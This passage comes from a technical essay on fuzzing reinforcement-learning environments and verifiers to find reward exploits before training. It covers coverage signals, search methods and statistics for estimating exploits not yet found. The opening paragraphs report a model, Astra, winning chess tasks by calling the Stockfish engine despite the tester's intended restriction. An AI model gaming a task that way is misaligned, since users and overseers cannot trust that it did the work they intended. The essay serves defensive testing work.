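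There were few runs, but the fall from 20 in 20 to 1 in 10 is too large to be chance. Astra usually follows the restriction when the prompt spells it out. This doesn't prove that Astra misunderstood the original prompt, since a model could infer what the tester meant and still exploit loose wording. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objects that trying many phrasings and keeping the one that works is possible only in an experiment. Someone who relies on an AI system for real work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend.

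If the environment were used for training, Hoang's fix would leave the flaw in place. It changed only the prompt, so a win with Stockfish would still earn 1 point and an honest loss would earn 0. In the ten games with the new wording, Astra won one and lost nine. Training on those scores would favor whatever wins and would probably teach the model to ignore the new wording. Designers who decide that engine use is an exploit have to enforce that decision in the verifier, for example by checking which programs the agent ran. They can then fuzz that check.

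## Running the search: coverage signals and searchers

A fuzzer with a good oracle still has to produce runs worth judging. It uses a coverage signal to select which runs to keep and build on, and a searcher to choose the actions. The searcher may be a random number generator or a trained agent.

### AFL and its power schedules

AFL, the fuzzer that AFL++ extends, measures coverage in edges, which are jumps from one block of code to another. Paliath, Trickel and colleagues, in *SandPuppy*, explain that AFL turns each edge into a position in a table and adds 1 to the counter there whenever the program makes that jump. AFL then sorts each counter into one of eight ranges (1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more), so running a loop 50 times instead of 40 doesn't count as new. In simplified form, the algorithm is:

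```
queue = initial inputs
seen  = {}                     # edges and hit-count ranges so far
repeat until time runs out:
    for s in queue:
        repeat energy(s) times:
            t = mutate(s)
            result, edges = run(program, t)
            if result is a crash:
                save t as a crash
            else if edges has anything not in seen:
                add t to queue
                add edges to seen
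```

In environment fuzzing, the oracle replaces the crash check. Exploits should also stay in the queue, because the episode continues after an exploit and may lead to another.

The energy of an input is the number of mutations it gets. AFL bases it mainly on how fast the input runs and how many edges it covers. This wastes effort, since most mutations follow the same few well-worn paths. AFLFast, which Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury describe in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain* (2017), gives more energy to inputs on rare paths:

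energy(s) = min( (α(s) / β) × 2^n(s) / f(s), M )

Here α(s) is the energy AFL would have given, β is a constant greater than 1, n(s) is how many times the fuzzer has picked s, f(s) is how many generated inputs have followed the same path, and M is a cap. Suppose α/β is 100 and the fuzzer has picked an input five times. If only 10 generated inputs have followed its path, it gets 100 × 32 / 10 = 320 mutations. If 3,200 have, it gets one mutation. The factor 2^n doubles each time the fuzzer returns to an input, so an input on a rare path gets few mutations at first and more later.

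This schedule can work for environments if f(s) counts visits to a region of the state space instead of a path through the code. The other defaults may suit small file parsers better than simulators whose runs last thousands of steps. Fioraldi, Mantovani and colleagues point out in *Registered Report* that many of AFL's design choices remain untested and that people often copy them unchanged.

### Why code coverage runs out in a simulator

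In a hypothetical simulator, an agent pushes a puck along a 10-meter track with a 15-centimeter-thick wall starting at the 8-meter mark. Every 0.02 seconds, the program applies the agent's push, moves the puck, and puts it back if it is inside the wall. A puck traveling faster than 7.5 m/s covers more than 15 centimeters per step, so it can be in front of the wall at one check and behind it at the next.

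If the program has 40 edges, AFL can discover at most 320 combinations of edge and range, and within minutes it will probably find most of the ones it can reach. An edge that runs at every step of a 500-step episode has a count in the top range. When the puck skips the wall, AFL records no new combination, just as with the dash through the wall in the grid game. It also discards the earlier runs in which the puck was only getting faster, although the search needed to build on those runs.

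Some flaws involve no faulty code. *Analysis of Incremental Design Changes in Video Games with Automatic Exploration* (Chang, 2022) describes an update to a popular modification of the game RimWorld. A stray edit deleted one period from a data file, changing an armor value from 0.01 to 001. The game read this as 1, which made any character wearing underwear invulnerable. The game didn't crash or report an error, and Chang learned of the problem the next morning from nearly 50 bug reports. Testing could have run every line of code without revealing it.

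Paliath and colleagues found a similar gap in ordinary software. They ran five fuzzers on PcapPlusPlus, a library for handling network traffic, and found 11 new bugs. All five executed the code containing one of these bugs, but only one fuzzer triggered the bug, because that fuzzer was also tracking a length the program had calculated.

### Adding state to the signal

IJON, an extension of AFL, lets a developer add values like that length to the coverage signal, usually with one line of code. RUB-SysSec's *IJON SPACE EXPLORER*, the tool's public repository, lists the available annotations. IJON_SET(x) treats every new value of x as new coverage, and IJON_MAX(x) does so only for a new maximum. A related function keeps a separate maximum for each of many slots. For Super Mario Bros., a suitable line would be:

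```
ijon_max(pos_y, world_pos);
```

This keeps the run that got farthest to the right at each height. With a single overall maximum, the fuzzer might keep only the run that got farthest overall, even if Mario was at the bottom of a pit. In a training environment, a developer could record the highest reward for each region in the same way, so that the fuzzer still keeps runs with odd behavior in one region when another region has a higher score.

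RUB-SysSec recommends running IJON alongside ordinary fuzzers, which pick up its solutions and ignore the intermediate inputs. AFL++ now also includes IJON's annotations, and *afl 0.18.1* on Docs.rs includes a 31-by-31 maze as an example.

Someone still has to choose the variables. SandPuppy, the tool that Paliath and colleagues built, automates this:

1. Fuzz the program for an hour and record every value of every integer variable.
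2. Discard constants and variables that only switch between 0 and 1.
3. Look for counters, for variables whose changes track the length of the input, and for related pairs such as x and y coordinates.
4. Build several versions of the program, each with a different signal, and fuzz them in parallel while they share inputs.
5. Repeat with the new inputs, which may reach code that uses other variables.

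SandPuppy treats two variables as related if the program changes them equally often, on the same number of lines, and within six lines of each other. In Super Mario Bros., it picked the same position variables that IJON's developers had chosen by hand.

Paliath and colleagues compared the three tools on all 32 levels, with three runs per level:

| Fuzzer | Solved in every run | Solved in some runs | Never solved |
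|---|---|---|---|
| AFL | 0 | 4 | 28 |
| IJON | 26 | 2 | 4 |
| SandPuppy | 28 | 2 | 2 |

AFL and SandPuppy had up to 200 hours. SandPuppy finished the first level in a median of 28 hours, while AFL typically got 69 percent of the way through. AFL clearly did much worse than SandPuppy and IJON, but IJON's results don't include times, so it is harder to compare with SandPuppy.

The best signal depends on the program, so it makes sense to try several briefly before a long run. On libtpms, a software version of a security chip, SandPuppy found 13,964 distinct command sequences in 24 hours, compared with 1,170 when it tracked randomly chosen variables. It found 43,073 when it used only one of its four kinds of signal, the order in which certain variables changed. But on an image library, leaving out that signal raised code coverage from 32.1 to 34.5 percent. SandPuppy tracks only integers, so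 a tester would first have to round the floating-point positions and speeds in a physics engine.

SandPuppy and IJON both failed on level 2-1, where changes to the test version stop Mario from using a spring. IJON's developers thought the level might be impossible. *Nyx-Net* (2021) describes a fuzzer that, in two of its three configurations, regularly completed the level with a wall-jump glitch. This is good evidence that a fuzzer can find an exploit without a rule describing it, since the fuzzer only had to keep making progress through the level.

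Nyx-Net differs from IJON mainly in its snapshots. If a difficult jump comes 1,500 frames into a level, a fuzzer that starts from the beginning spends more than 1,500 frames on each attempt. One that restores a snapshot from 100 frames before the jump can make about 15 attempts in the same time. When it used snapshots most aggressively, Nyx-Net solved levels 11 times faster than IJON on average, with speedups ranging from 1.8 to 29.8 times. On 52 processor cores, it solved the first level in less than the 26 seconds a speedrunner needs to play it.

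### Dividing the state space into cells

Go-Explore, an exploration algorithm from reinforcement learning, also returns to saved states. It groups similar states into cells and keeps an archive with one route to each cell. As *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) describes it, the algorithm repeatedly picks a cell, returns to it and takes random actions. It adds any new cell it reaches to the archive, and it replaces a cell's stored route when it finds one with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer steps.

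Designers can define cells in different ways. The original *Go-Explore* (2019) shrank each Atari frame to an 11-by-8-pixel grayscale image with eight brightness levels, which requires no knowledge of the game. *First return, then explore* (2020) also tried cells based on the room, the coordinates, the level and the keys the player held. Agents trained on the routes found with these cells averaged 1,731,645 points in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with a human record of 1.2 million. The version for text-based games built its cells from the words on the screen and the score so far. Including the score is useful for finding exploits because it separates two visits to the same place that earned different rewards.

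For the puck, cells of 1 meter by 2 m/s divide the track and a speed range of −10 to 10 m/s into 10 × 10 = 100 cells. Suppose a gentle push first accelerates the puck at 1 m/s², so it reaches the wall at 4 m/s. In a second run, a hard push accelerates it at 5 m/s², and it arrives at 8.9 m/s. Up to the wall, the runs fill these cells:

| Signal | New cells in the gentle run | New cells in the hard run |
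|---|---|---|
| Position only | 8 | 0 |
| Position and velocity | 8 | 11 |

If the fuzzer tracked only position, it would discard the hard run. That would be a mistake, even though the wall stops the puck this time, with the puck at 7.92 meters at one check and at 8.10 meters, inside the wall, at the next. To get through, the puck has to be in the last 3 centimeters before the wall at one of the checks. It moves about 18 centimeters per step, so if small changes to the pushes shift its position evenly, about one attempt in six will succeed. A fuzzer that has saved this run will find the flaw almost immediately.

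Finer cells can separate states that coarse ones merge, but the memory and time they require grow quickly. The next table extends the example to a puck on a 10-by-10-meter floor, with two coordinates and two velocities. It assumes that each saved state takes 10 kilobytes and that the fuzzer makes 1,000 attempts from every cell at 10,000 attempts per second.

| Cell size | Cells on the track | Cells on the floor | Storage for the floor | Time for the floor |
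|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m, 2 m/s | 100 | 10,000 | 100 MB | 17 minutes |
| 0.5 m, 1 m/s | 400 | 160,000 | 1.6 GB | 4.4 hours |
| 0.1 m, 0.2 m/s | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 TB | 116 days |

With k quantities, halving the cell size multiplies the number of cells by 2^k. The factor is 4 for the track and 16 for the floor, but about a trillion for a robot with 20 joint angles and 20 joint speeds. For such a robot, testers need to summarize the state in a few numbers, and their choice of numbers affects which exploits they find.

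### The walker and the flowers

Batra and colleagues summarized the movement of a simulated humanoid by how much of the time each foot touched the ground, from 0 (never) to 1 (always). Their algorithm, PPGA, looks for a different way of walking for every combination of these values. Scoring 0 for both feet seemed impossible. Dharna and colleagues report that when the researchers removed a standard rule that ends the episode if the torso drops too low, the humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips. It kept its torso and hands in the air, and both feet scored close to 0.

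An algorithm that kept only the fastest walkers might never have tried this. A tester can use the same idea by listing, before the search starts, the cells that the designers believe are unreachable, and having a person review anything that fills one. In the grid game, "beyond the wall without the key" would be on the list. The humanoid's trick also shows how much can depend on a rule that designers added mainly to save computing time. Testers should search under the rules that training will use, then remove rules one at a time to see what each was preventing.

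Rewarding novelty can also mislead a search. Whidden (2024) trained an agent to play Pokémon Red and rewarded it for seeing new screens. The program shrank each screen and compared it with the stored ones. If none was close enough, it rewarded the agent and stored the new screen. At first this worked well, and the agent left its starting room and went outside. It then stayed in one part of the first town because the animated flowers and water and the walking characters there kept combining to produce new screens. Whidden fixed this by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

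A fuzzer can likewise fill its archive with copies of one situation. If the signal includes a clock or the state of a random number generator, every step will look new. Before a long run, the tester can check for this by having the agent do nothing for 1,000 steps and counting the new cells. If there are many, something irrelevant is driving the signal. Raising the threshold, as Whidden did, can also hide differences that matter. With velocity cells 20 m/s wide, for example, the slow and fast pucks would look the same. Dropping the irrelevant variables is better when the tester can identify them.

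### Comparing searchers

| Searcher | Cost | Suited to | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random input | Very low | Shallow flaws, and as a baseline | Long or precise sequences |
| Coverage-guided fuzzer | Low per run, but many runs | Deep states that the signal distinguishes | States that the signal merges |
| Curiosity-driven agent | Hours or days of training | Places that take skill to reach | Exploits in familiar places |
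| Agent trained on the real reward | Similar | The most profitable exploits | Less profitable ones |
| Language-model attacker | High per attempt | Verifiers, files and written rules | Exploits that depend on exact timing |

The way a program generates random input affects which button sequences it is likely to produce. If it presses or releases each button with equal probability on every frame, the chance of holding the jump button for 30 frames is 1 in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. A program that sometimes repeats the previous frame's buttons will do this far more often, so testers should try several kinds of random input before deciding that a more complex search is better.

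Antithesis, a company that sells a testing platform, ran into a related problem with the Nintendo game Gradius. Pressing up and down together moves the player's ship down, so random input kept sinking it into the ground. The company says it fixed this by deciding at random on each frame whether to change each button. It also says it first gave its system information about weapons, upgrades and positions, then deleted almost all of that and searched for the longest run in which the ship didn't die. This was enough to beat the game. The ship took speed upgrades, clipped through walls, and hid from one boss in a corner until the boss gave up.

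The game reduces the number of lives only after the death animation ends. To keep the system from treating a ship that was already exploding as promising, Antithesis had to find the value in memory that shows the animation is playing. Environment developers face the same issue if they save states in which the episode is effectively over but the program hasn't recorded it yet.

In another post, Antithesis says that its system beat Super Mario Bros. in about 45 minutes on a 2018-era workstation processor, given only Mario's coordinates and the level number. The system also reached the Minus World, an area that players normally enter through a glitch. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, and they don't include baselines or the number of failed attempts. Especially alongside the academic results for Mario, they make it plausible that a fuzzer can achieve a lot with saved states and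 a short goal, but they don't show how Antithesis compares with other fuzzers.

Saved states help less when a flaw gives no sign of partial progress. Antithesis describes a text converter that got one of 1,114,112 possible characters wrong. Testing one character gives no hint about which other character fails, so guidance is useless, but a program can test every character in about a second. For small, separate parts of an environment, trying every input is often the best method.

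Starting a search from recorded human play can also get it past an obstacle. Chang used a search that grows a tree of saved states toward randomly chosen targets. In The Legend of Zelda, it stopped finding new areas because it never found the door to the dungeon. Starting from points along a person's recorded play solved this, and the search then covered far more of the game than a human tester did in the same time. Even a short recording of the designers playing is probably worth including in the initial inputs.

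**Curiosity-driven agents.** Some places require movement too skilled for random actions. Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested a map 500 meters on a side at the game company Electronic Arts (EA), with jumps, elevators and walls to climb. They stored visited points at least 5 meters apart and gave the agent the following reward for being near a point it had visited N times:

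R = 0.5 × (1 − N / 500)

Reaching a new point earns a reward of almost 0.5, which falls to zero after 500 visits. Spacing the points more closely would have meant storing and comparing more of them, while spacing them farther apart would have made rewards too rare to learn from. Agents usually restarted at rarely visited points, much as AFLFast favors rare paths.

Running in parallel, 320 agents covered 90 percent of the map in about 24 hours. Agents acting at random reached only the easy areas, even though they also restarted from saved points. The researchers had planted bugs such as a wall segment without collision, and they recorded the route whenever an agent crossed the edge of the permitted area. This crossing served as the oracle, so nobody had to watch the agents.

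Gordillo and colleagues describe Wuji, an earlier system that combined reinforcement learning with evolutionary search to explore two commercial combat games. In *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025) found that cooperating agents covered more of a 3D game in less time than a single agent. But map coverage is only a partial measure for finding exploits, because an agent can visit every room without trying the sequence of actions that earns unlimited points in one of them.

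**Agents trained on the real reward** search directly for behavior that earns a high reward. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that EA's first study of this kind, by Bergdahl and colleagues in 2020, used a reward defined by the tester and found exploits in first-person shooter scenarios. The weakness of this method is that each training run settles on one solution. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) tested the computer-controlled goalie in a development version of EA's ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained 20 agents to score, each with a different random seed. All 20 ended up with one of two shots, nine with the first and eleven with the second.

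The researchers then trained agents one after another, and stopped rewarding goals that resembled an earlier agent's. A goal counted as similar if it used the same type of shot from within 2 meters. Ten rounds took 14 hours on a single PC, and 30 rounds took 48 hours. In the first run, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had found in sessions lasting hours. The researchers used an outdated version of the game in which those exploits still worked. They don't say how many known exploits the agents missed, so we can't tell what share of exploits the method finds.

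Some strategies may be legitimate hockey, so a person has to review the list. The tester can also give the method known strategies at the start, including legitimate ones, so that it looks for others. This addresses a common problem with using the training algorithm as a fuzzer, where one large exploit hides all the smaller ones until somebody fixes it.

**Language-model attackers.** A model can read the task and guess what a verifier probably checks, as the attackers in the terminal audit did. But each attempt takes many model calls and commands, and a fuzzer can run thousands of episodes of a simple game in the same time. Results also vary between models. Rajan's corrupted outputs exposed faulty verifiers that an agent had missed. It therefore makes sense to use models to come up with new attacks and a fuzzer to vary the ones that work.

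### Fuzzing a trained policy

When a fuzzer finds a failure in a trained policy, developers have to change the agent, whereas fixing an environment flaw removes it for every later agent. Studies of policy fuzzers are still useful for comparing search methods. In their July 2026 comparison of policy fuzzers with random testing, Kang and colleagues gave each method 12 hours per task and repeated everything five times. They counted these failures on average:

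| Method | How it guides the search | Car on a hill | Two-legged robot | City driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | Favors starts where small changes affect the outcome | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 |
| Random testing | No guidance | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 |
| QDFuzz | Keeps a varied set of behaviors | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 |
| G-Model | Generates unusual starts with a trained model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 |
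| CureFuzz | Rewards novelty | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 |
| SeqDivFuzz | Stops runs that resemble earlier ones | 1,048 | 97 | 77 |

Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks and fourth on driving. Kang and colleagues conclude that guidance matters more as tasks get harder. Testing speed probably also explains much of the pattern. On the car task, random testing completed 626,885 tests and CureFuzz only 86,480, because CureFuzz also trained a neural network. In the driving simulator, every method completed roughly 2,000 tests, since the simulator itself took most of the time. An environment developer can expect elaborate guidance to slow testing greatly when the simulator is fast but relatively little when it is slow.

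The number of failures can also be misleading. Kang and colleagues count two failures as different if they have different starting points or trajectories, so thousands may have the same cause. When they grouped failures by behavior, MDPFuzz's 291 driving failures fell into two groups, while the 157 from random testing fell into about six and G-Model's 188 into about ten. The standard deviation of MDPFuzz's driving total across repeats was also 55 percent of the average. Likewise, a thousand runs through the same gap in an environment's wall are one flaw, so testers should group exploits by mechanism before comparing searchers.

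The methods hardly ever found failures from the same starting points, so two or three different searchers may reveal more than a longer run of the best one on the same budget. For a game, a reasonable combination would be random input, a fuzzer that tracks a few state variables, and an agent trained on the real reward with the exploits it has already found excluded. They can share saved states, so that the fuzzer can start from a state only the trained agent could reach.

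## Estimating what the search has missed

When the budget runs out, a developer knows how many exploits the fuzzer has found but not how many remain. Ecologists have the same problem when they survey insects in a rain forest, because the rarest species may never enter a trap. They use the number of species they caught only once or twice to estimate how many they missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies their methods to fuzzing.

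### Exploits as species

In Böhme's model, each test is an animal whose species depends on how the tester classifies runs. Species can be paths through the code, types of memory error or, in a training environment, kinds of exploit. Episodes without an exploit form another, very common species.

The discovery probability is the chance that the next test belongs to a species the search has not yet seen. Alan Turing worked out an estimate of it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. The Good–Turing estimate is

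U = f₁ / n

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once, called singletons. To see why it works, take one test out of the record and pretend that it comes next. It would be a discovery only if no other test had shown the same species, which is true of f₁ of the n tests.

Suppose a fuzzer has played 100,000 episodes and found 60 kinds of exploit, 12 of them once and 4 twice. The discovery probability is 12 / 100,000 = 0.00012, so the next new kind should take about 8,300 episodes to find.

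The Chao1 estimate of the total number of species also uses f₂, the number seen exactly twice:

total ≈ species found + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here that gives 60 + 144/8 = 78, so about 18 kinds are still missing. (The full formula multiplies the last term by (n − 1)/n, which makes no difference here.) The last term comes from assuming that all the rare kinds are equally likely and that each should have turned up λ times by now. If f₀ kinds have not turned up at all, then about f₀λ have turned up once and f₀λ²/2 twice, and substituting these into f₁²/(2f₂) gives exactly f₀. In the example, λ is two thirds, so each missing kind has a chance of about 1 in 150,000 per episode. In reality, some of the missing kinds will be rarer than others, which makes the estimate too low, so Chao1 is a lower bound.

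The estimate is also imprecise because it depends heavily on the four exploits that turned up twice. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 65 to 131 kinds. If none had turned up twice, the formula would change to f₁(f₁ − 1)/2 and the estimated total would be 126.

Böhme also gives a formula for predicting what more testing would find. In the example, another 100,000 episodes should reveal about nine new kinds. Ecologists' rule of thumb is not to predict beyond twice the original sample size, so a developer shouldn't use the formula to decide whether to do a run ten times as long.

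Böhme tried the estimates on a week-long AFL run against an image library:

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tested | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Discovery probability | 0.000007 | 0.0000008 |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

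By the end of the day, discoveries had become about ten times rarer. AFL normally displays only the time since the last new path, which would have led a tester to think that the search had run out of new paths after 12 hours but was finding them readily again by the end of the day.

The estimates of the total number of paths were less reliable than those of the discovery probability. The Chao1 estimate was 6,371 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24 hours. The 24-hour estimate was certainly too low, since AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week. The 12-hour estimate was probably too high, since the final estimate was 5,408.

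AFL found no crashes in that week. Böhme argues that such a run limits the chance that the next input crashes the program, though testers have often held that a run without bugs proves nothing, however long it lasts. A crash would have been a new species, so the discovery probability is an upper limit on that chance. The same reasoning applies to an environment in which a fuzzer has found no exploits. The tester counts the regions of the state space that the search has reached, and the estimated chance of reaching a new one is an upper limit on the chance that the next episode reveals an exploit. Any such limit covers only exploits that the oracle would recognize.

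### What counts as one kind

The count of 60 kinds in the example depends on which exploits the tester treats as the same. The next table shows how the estimates change if the tester groups the exploits differently.

| How the tester sorts the same episodes | Kinds found | Seen once | Seen twice | Discovery probability | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 60 | 12 | 4 | 0.00012 | 78 |
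| Six singletons turn out to be one gap in a wall | 55 | 6 | 4 | 0.00006 | 60 |
| Eight singletons turn out to be variants of common exploits | 52 | 4 | 4 | 0.00004 | 54 |
| Each exploit seen twice turns out to be two different ones | 64 | 20 | 0 | 0.0002 | 254 |

The fuzzer did the same thing in all four rows, yet the discovery probability varies fivefold and the estimated total nearly fivefold. A developer who wants to know how many repairs remain should sort by mechanism and set the sorting rules before looking at the estimates. Checking only the singletons, because they look odd, and merging them into familiar kinds can only lower the discovery probability. The common kinds need checking too, since a large group labeled "reached the treasure without the key" might contain one bug in the wall and another in the door.

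Counting crashes as bugs causes the same problem in ordinary fuzzing. AFL counts crashes as "unique" if they took different routes through the code, so it can count a single bug several times. The thousands of failing inputs in Xiao and colleagues' tests of physics engines likewise came from far fewer bugs. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, avoided this problem in part of their study by using 25 programs with known vulnerabilities and ending each run at the first crash. They also note the objection that AFL's main measure of progress, the number of inputs it has saved, depends on the order in which the fuzzer finds them.

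A single run can also produce many singletons at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give the example of an imaginary program with a long, rarely visited branch. After 99 tests there are 4 singletons, and Good–Turing gives 0.04. The 100th test enters the branch and covers about a thousand new pieces of code. The estimate jumps to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one singleton. Three of the 100 tests do, which gives 0.03.

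On eight real programs, their method's typical error was one fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who waited for the estimate to fall below a chosen threshold would have wasted about seven times as much testing time with Good–Turing as with their method.

Exploits can cluster in the same way. An agent that gets behind a wall may find several rewards there that it was supposed to earn separately. If the 12 singletons in the example came from only five episodes, the better estimate of the discovery probability would be 5 / 100,000, or 0.00005.

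### Why each new exploit costs more

Böhme and Falk studied how much extra computing power helps fuzzing. They used more than four processor-years of fuzzing on almost 300 open-source programs, with two coverage-guided fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer. They simulated extra machines by dividing every time stamp in recorded runs by two, four, eight and so on, as if the same inputs had arrived that much faster.

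Using more machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same bugs again. One machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to make 166 LibFuzzer runs crash, while 512 machines would have taken less than a minute. But finding additional bugs at a steady rate required exponentially more machines, because each doubling added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities. For the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line relating new vulnerabilities to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 97 percent of the variation.

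AFL's results on six larger programs were often worse than that. On the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. The XML library libxml2 was an exception, with a sudden late rise in coverage. When Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months, they found two separate straight lines, so a search that seems to have leveled off can still reach a new area.

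If each test has a chance p of finding a particular exploit, the probability of finding it within n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability stays close to zero while n is much smaller than 1/p and is close to one soon after n passes 1/p. In an environment with ten exploits, the first might have a chance of 1 in 1,000 per test and each of the others half the chance of the one before. A random search would then find an average of 2.3 exploits in 2,000 tests, 3.3 in 4,000, 4.3 in 8,000 and 5.3 in 16,000, or about one more each time the number of tests doubles.

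This pattern appears only when species differ widely in rarity. Böhme and Falk got it in a simulation with 1,000 species whose chances ranged from certain to about 1 in 4 billion. It disappears if all species are equally likely, because the search then finds nearly all of them at about the same time. Nobody seems to have measured how the rarities of exploits in training environments are distributed. The history of glitch hunting suggests a long tail, since a new glitch in Ocarina of Time turned up after 28 years. If so, Chao1's estimate of 78 kinds is only a minimum, and the exploits beyond it may take far longer to find than the first 60 did.

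Searching again for a known exploit after a patch takes little compute, and doubling the number of machines halves the time. For unknown exploits, it is usually better to raise p than n. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about their results, several said that better mutations and feedback would help more than additional machines. Starting the search from a saved state close to a flaw can raise p by orders of magnitude.

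The scaled recordings assume that every machine immediately has every input the others have saved. In a small test with 32 real copies of a coverage-guided fuzzer, the copies that didn't share inputs scaled little better than fuzzers with no coverage guidance.

Experience with long-running fuzzing is broadly consistent with this. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source projects in short, repeated sessions. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) studied about 1.12 million of these sessions in 878 projects. Many bugs were already in the code when a project joined, so the service found a lot of them early, but code coverage kept rising afterwards. Bugs were more likely to turn up when coverage had changed in either direction. The paper also cites an earlier study in which recent code changes had introduced 77 percent of the bugs. An environment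 that changes every week therefore needs a new estimate after each change, because the old estimate applies to the earlier version.

### When the search changes its own odds

Good–Turing and Chao1 assume that each species' chance of turning up stays the same throughout the search. A fuzzer that plays random episodes from a fixed start meets this assumption, but a coverage-guided fuzzer doesn't, because every input it saves makes similar inputs more likely. Researchers call the resulting error adaptive bias, and power schedules that favor rare paths add to it.

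In the running example, suppose the fuzzer saves the state just before each of its 12 singleton exploits and tries 1,000 variations from there. It will probably trigger all of them again within minutes. No singletons then remain, so the estimated discovery probability falls to zero and the estimated total to 60, even though the fuzzer still hasn't found the 18 missing kinds.

Böhme discussed adaptive bias in 2018 but expected it to shrink as a run went on, and found that the estimates performed reasonably well for AFL. But the run on the image library already gave cause for concern. Ten minutes in, the method predicted that AFL would cover 71.7 percent of the code by 15 minutes, and it covered 83.3 percent.

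In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimates systematically and substantially understate the remaining risk for coverage-guided fuzzers. A tester who stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to fall that low. They proposed estimators that account for this bias.

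Another correction works on short stretches of the run, during which the odds change little. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues (2024) shuffled the records within each stretch so that they resembled the output of an unguided fuzzer. They then estimated the rate of new coverage in each stretch and extended the trend. On four of five programs, their predictions had about a tenth of the standard method's error or less.

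These results and those of Lee and Böhme show opposite errors. Adaptive bias makes the standard estimate too low, while code that always runs together makes it too high. Without knowing which effect is larger in a particular environment, a developer can't simply add a safety margin.

It is also unclear how far to trust estimates of the total. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) is a registered report, which sets out the method before the experiment, so it has no results. The researchers planned to test 12 estimators on 100 artificial programs for which they would know exactly how much code a fuzzer could reach. On real programs, they would record coverage in blocks of different lengths, such as 5, 15 or 60 minutes, because a reliable estimate shouldn't depend on the block length. A 2024 study that they cite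 found such estimates unreliable in a related kind of testing, where block size did affect the answer.

*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026), another registered report, proposes to test a popular stopping rule, which says the estimates become trustworthy once the number of species seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. The running example, with 12 species seen once and 4 seen twice, does not yet meet this condition, and neither did Böhme's AFL run after a day. A proof supports part of the rule, but only when all species are equally likely. A fuzzer that keeps returning to its own discoveries could also meet the condition too early, as in the case where all 12 singletons disappear.

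The simplest precaution is to set aside part of the budget, perhaps a tenth, for episodes that always begin at the normal start and ignore everything the guided search has learned. The standard estimates apply to these episodes. Exploits that only the guided search finds directly indicate how much the unguided episodes miss. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that testers have another advantage over ecologists because they can compare predictions with what the same search later finds. If the estimate for the next 100,000 episodes was nine new kinds and the fuzzer found 25, the developer should not trust the next estimate.

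### From the fuzzer's odds to the agent's

Even a perfect estimate applies only to inputs like those the fuzzer generates. Böhme compares this to a net that can't trap anything smaller than its mesh. For example, a fuzzer that never presses two opposite buttons at once has zero probability of discovering any exploit that requires it.

Suppose for the moment that the agent plays exactly like the fuzzer. It still has one great advantage, the number of episodes. The table shows how likely it is to meet an exploit that has a chance of 1 in 100,000 per episode:

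| Training episodes | Probability of at least one encounter |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.995% |

A fuzzer that runs 100,000 episodes therefore misses this exploit 37 percent of the time, while an agent that trains for a million episodes is almost certain to run into it. In the running example, the 18 missing kinds each occur once in 150,000 episodes, which gives a discovery probability of only 0.00012 per episode. Over a million episodes, however, the agent would run into any given one of them with a probability of 99.9 percent.

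If a fuzzer has played n random episodes without a single exploit, the chance of an exploit per episode is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Over N training episodes, the agent's chance of meeting one is at most about 3N/n. To get that below 5 percent, n has to be more than 60 times N. Few developers can run 60 times as many fuzzing episodes as training episodes, so random episodes alone can't show that an environment is safe for a long training run. Developers have to rely mostly on targeted tests and a guided search.

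In practice, the agent soon stops playing like the fuzzer, because training favors rewarded actions. Suppose the chance of meeting the exploit starts at 1 in 100,000 per episode and doubles every 10,000 episodes as the agent gets better at reaching that part of the environment. After 40,000 episodes, the probability of at least one encounter is 78 percent, compared with 33 percent if the chance had stayed constant. Training can also make an encounter less likely, since an agent that has settled on the intended route may hardly ever visit the part of the environment with the flaw.

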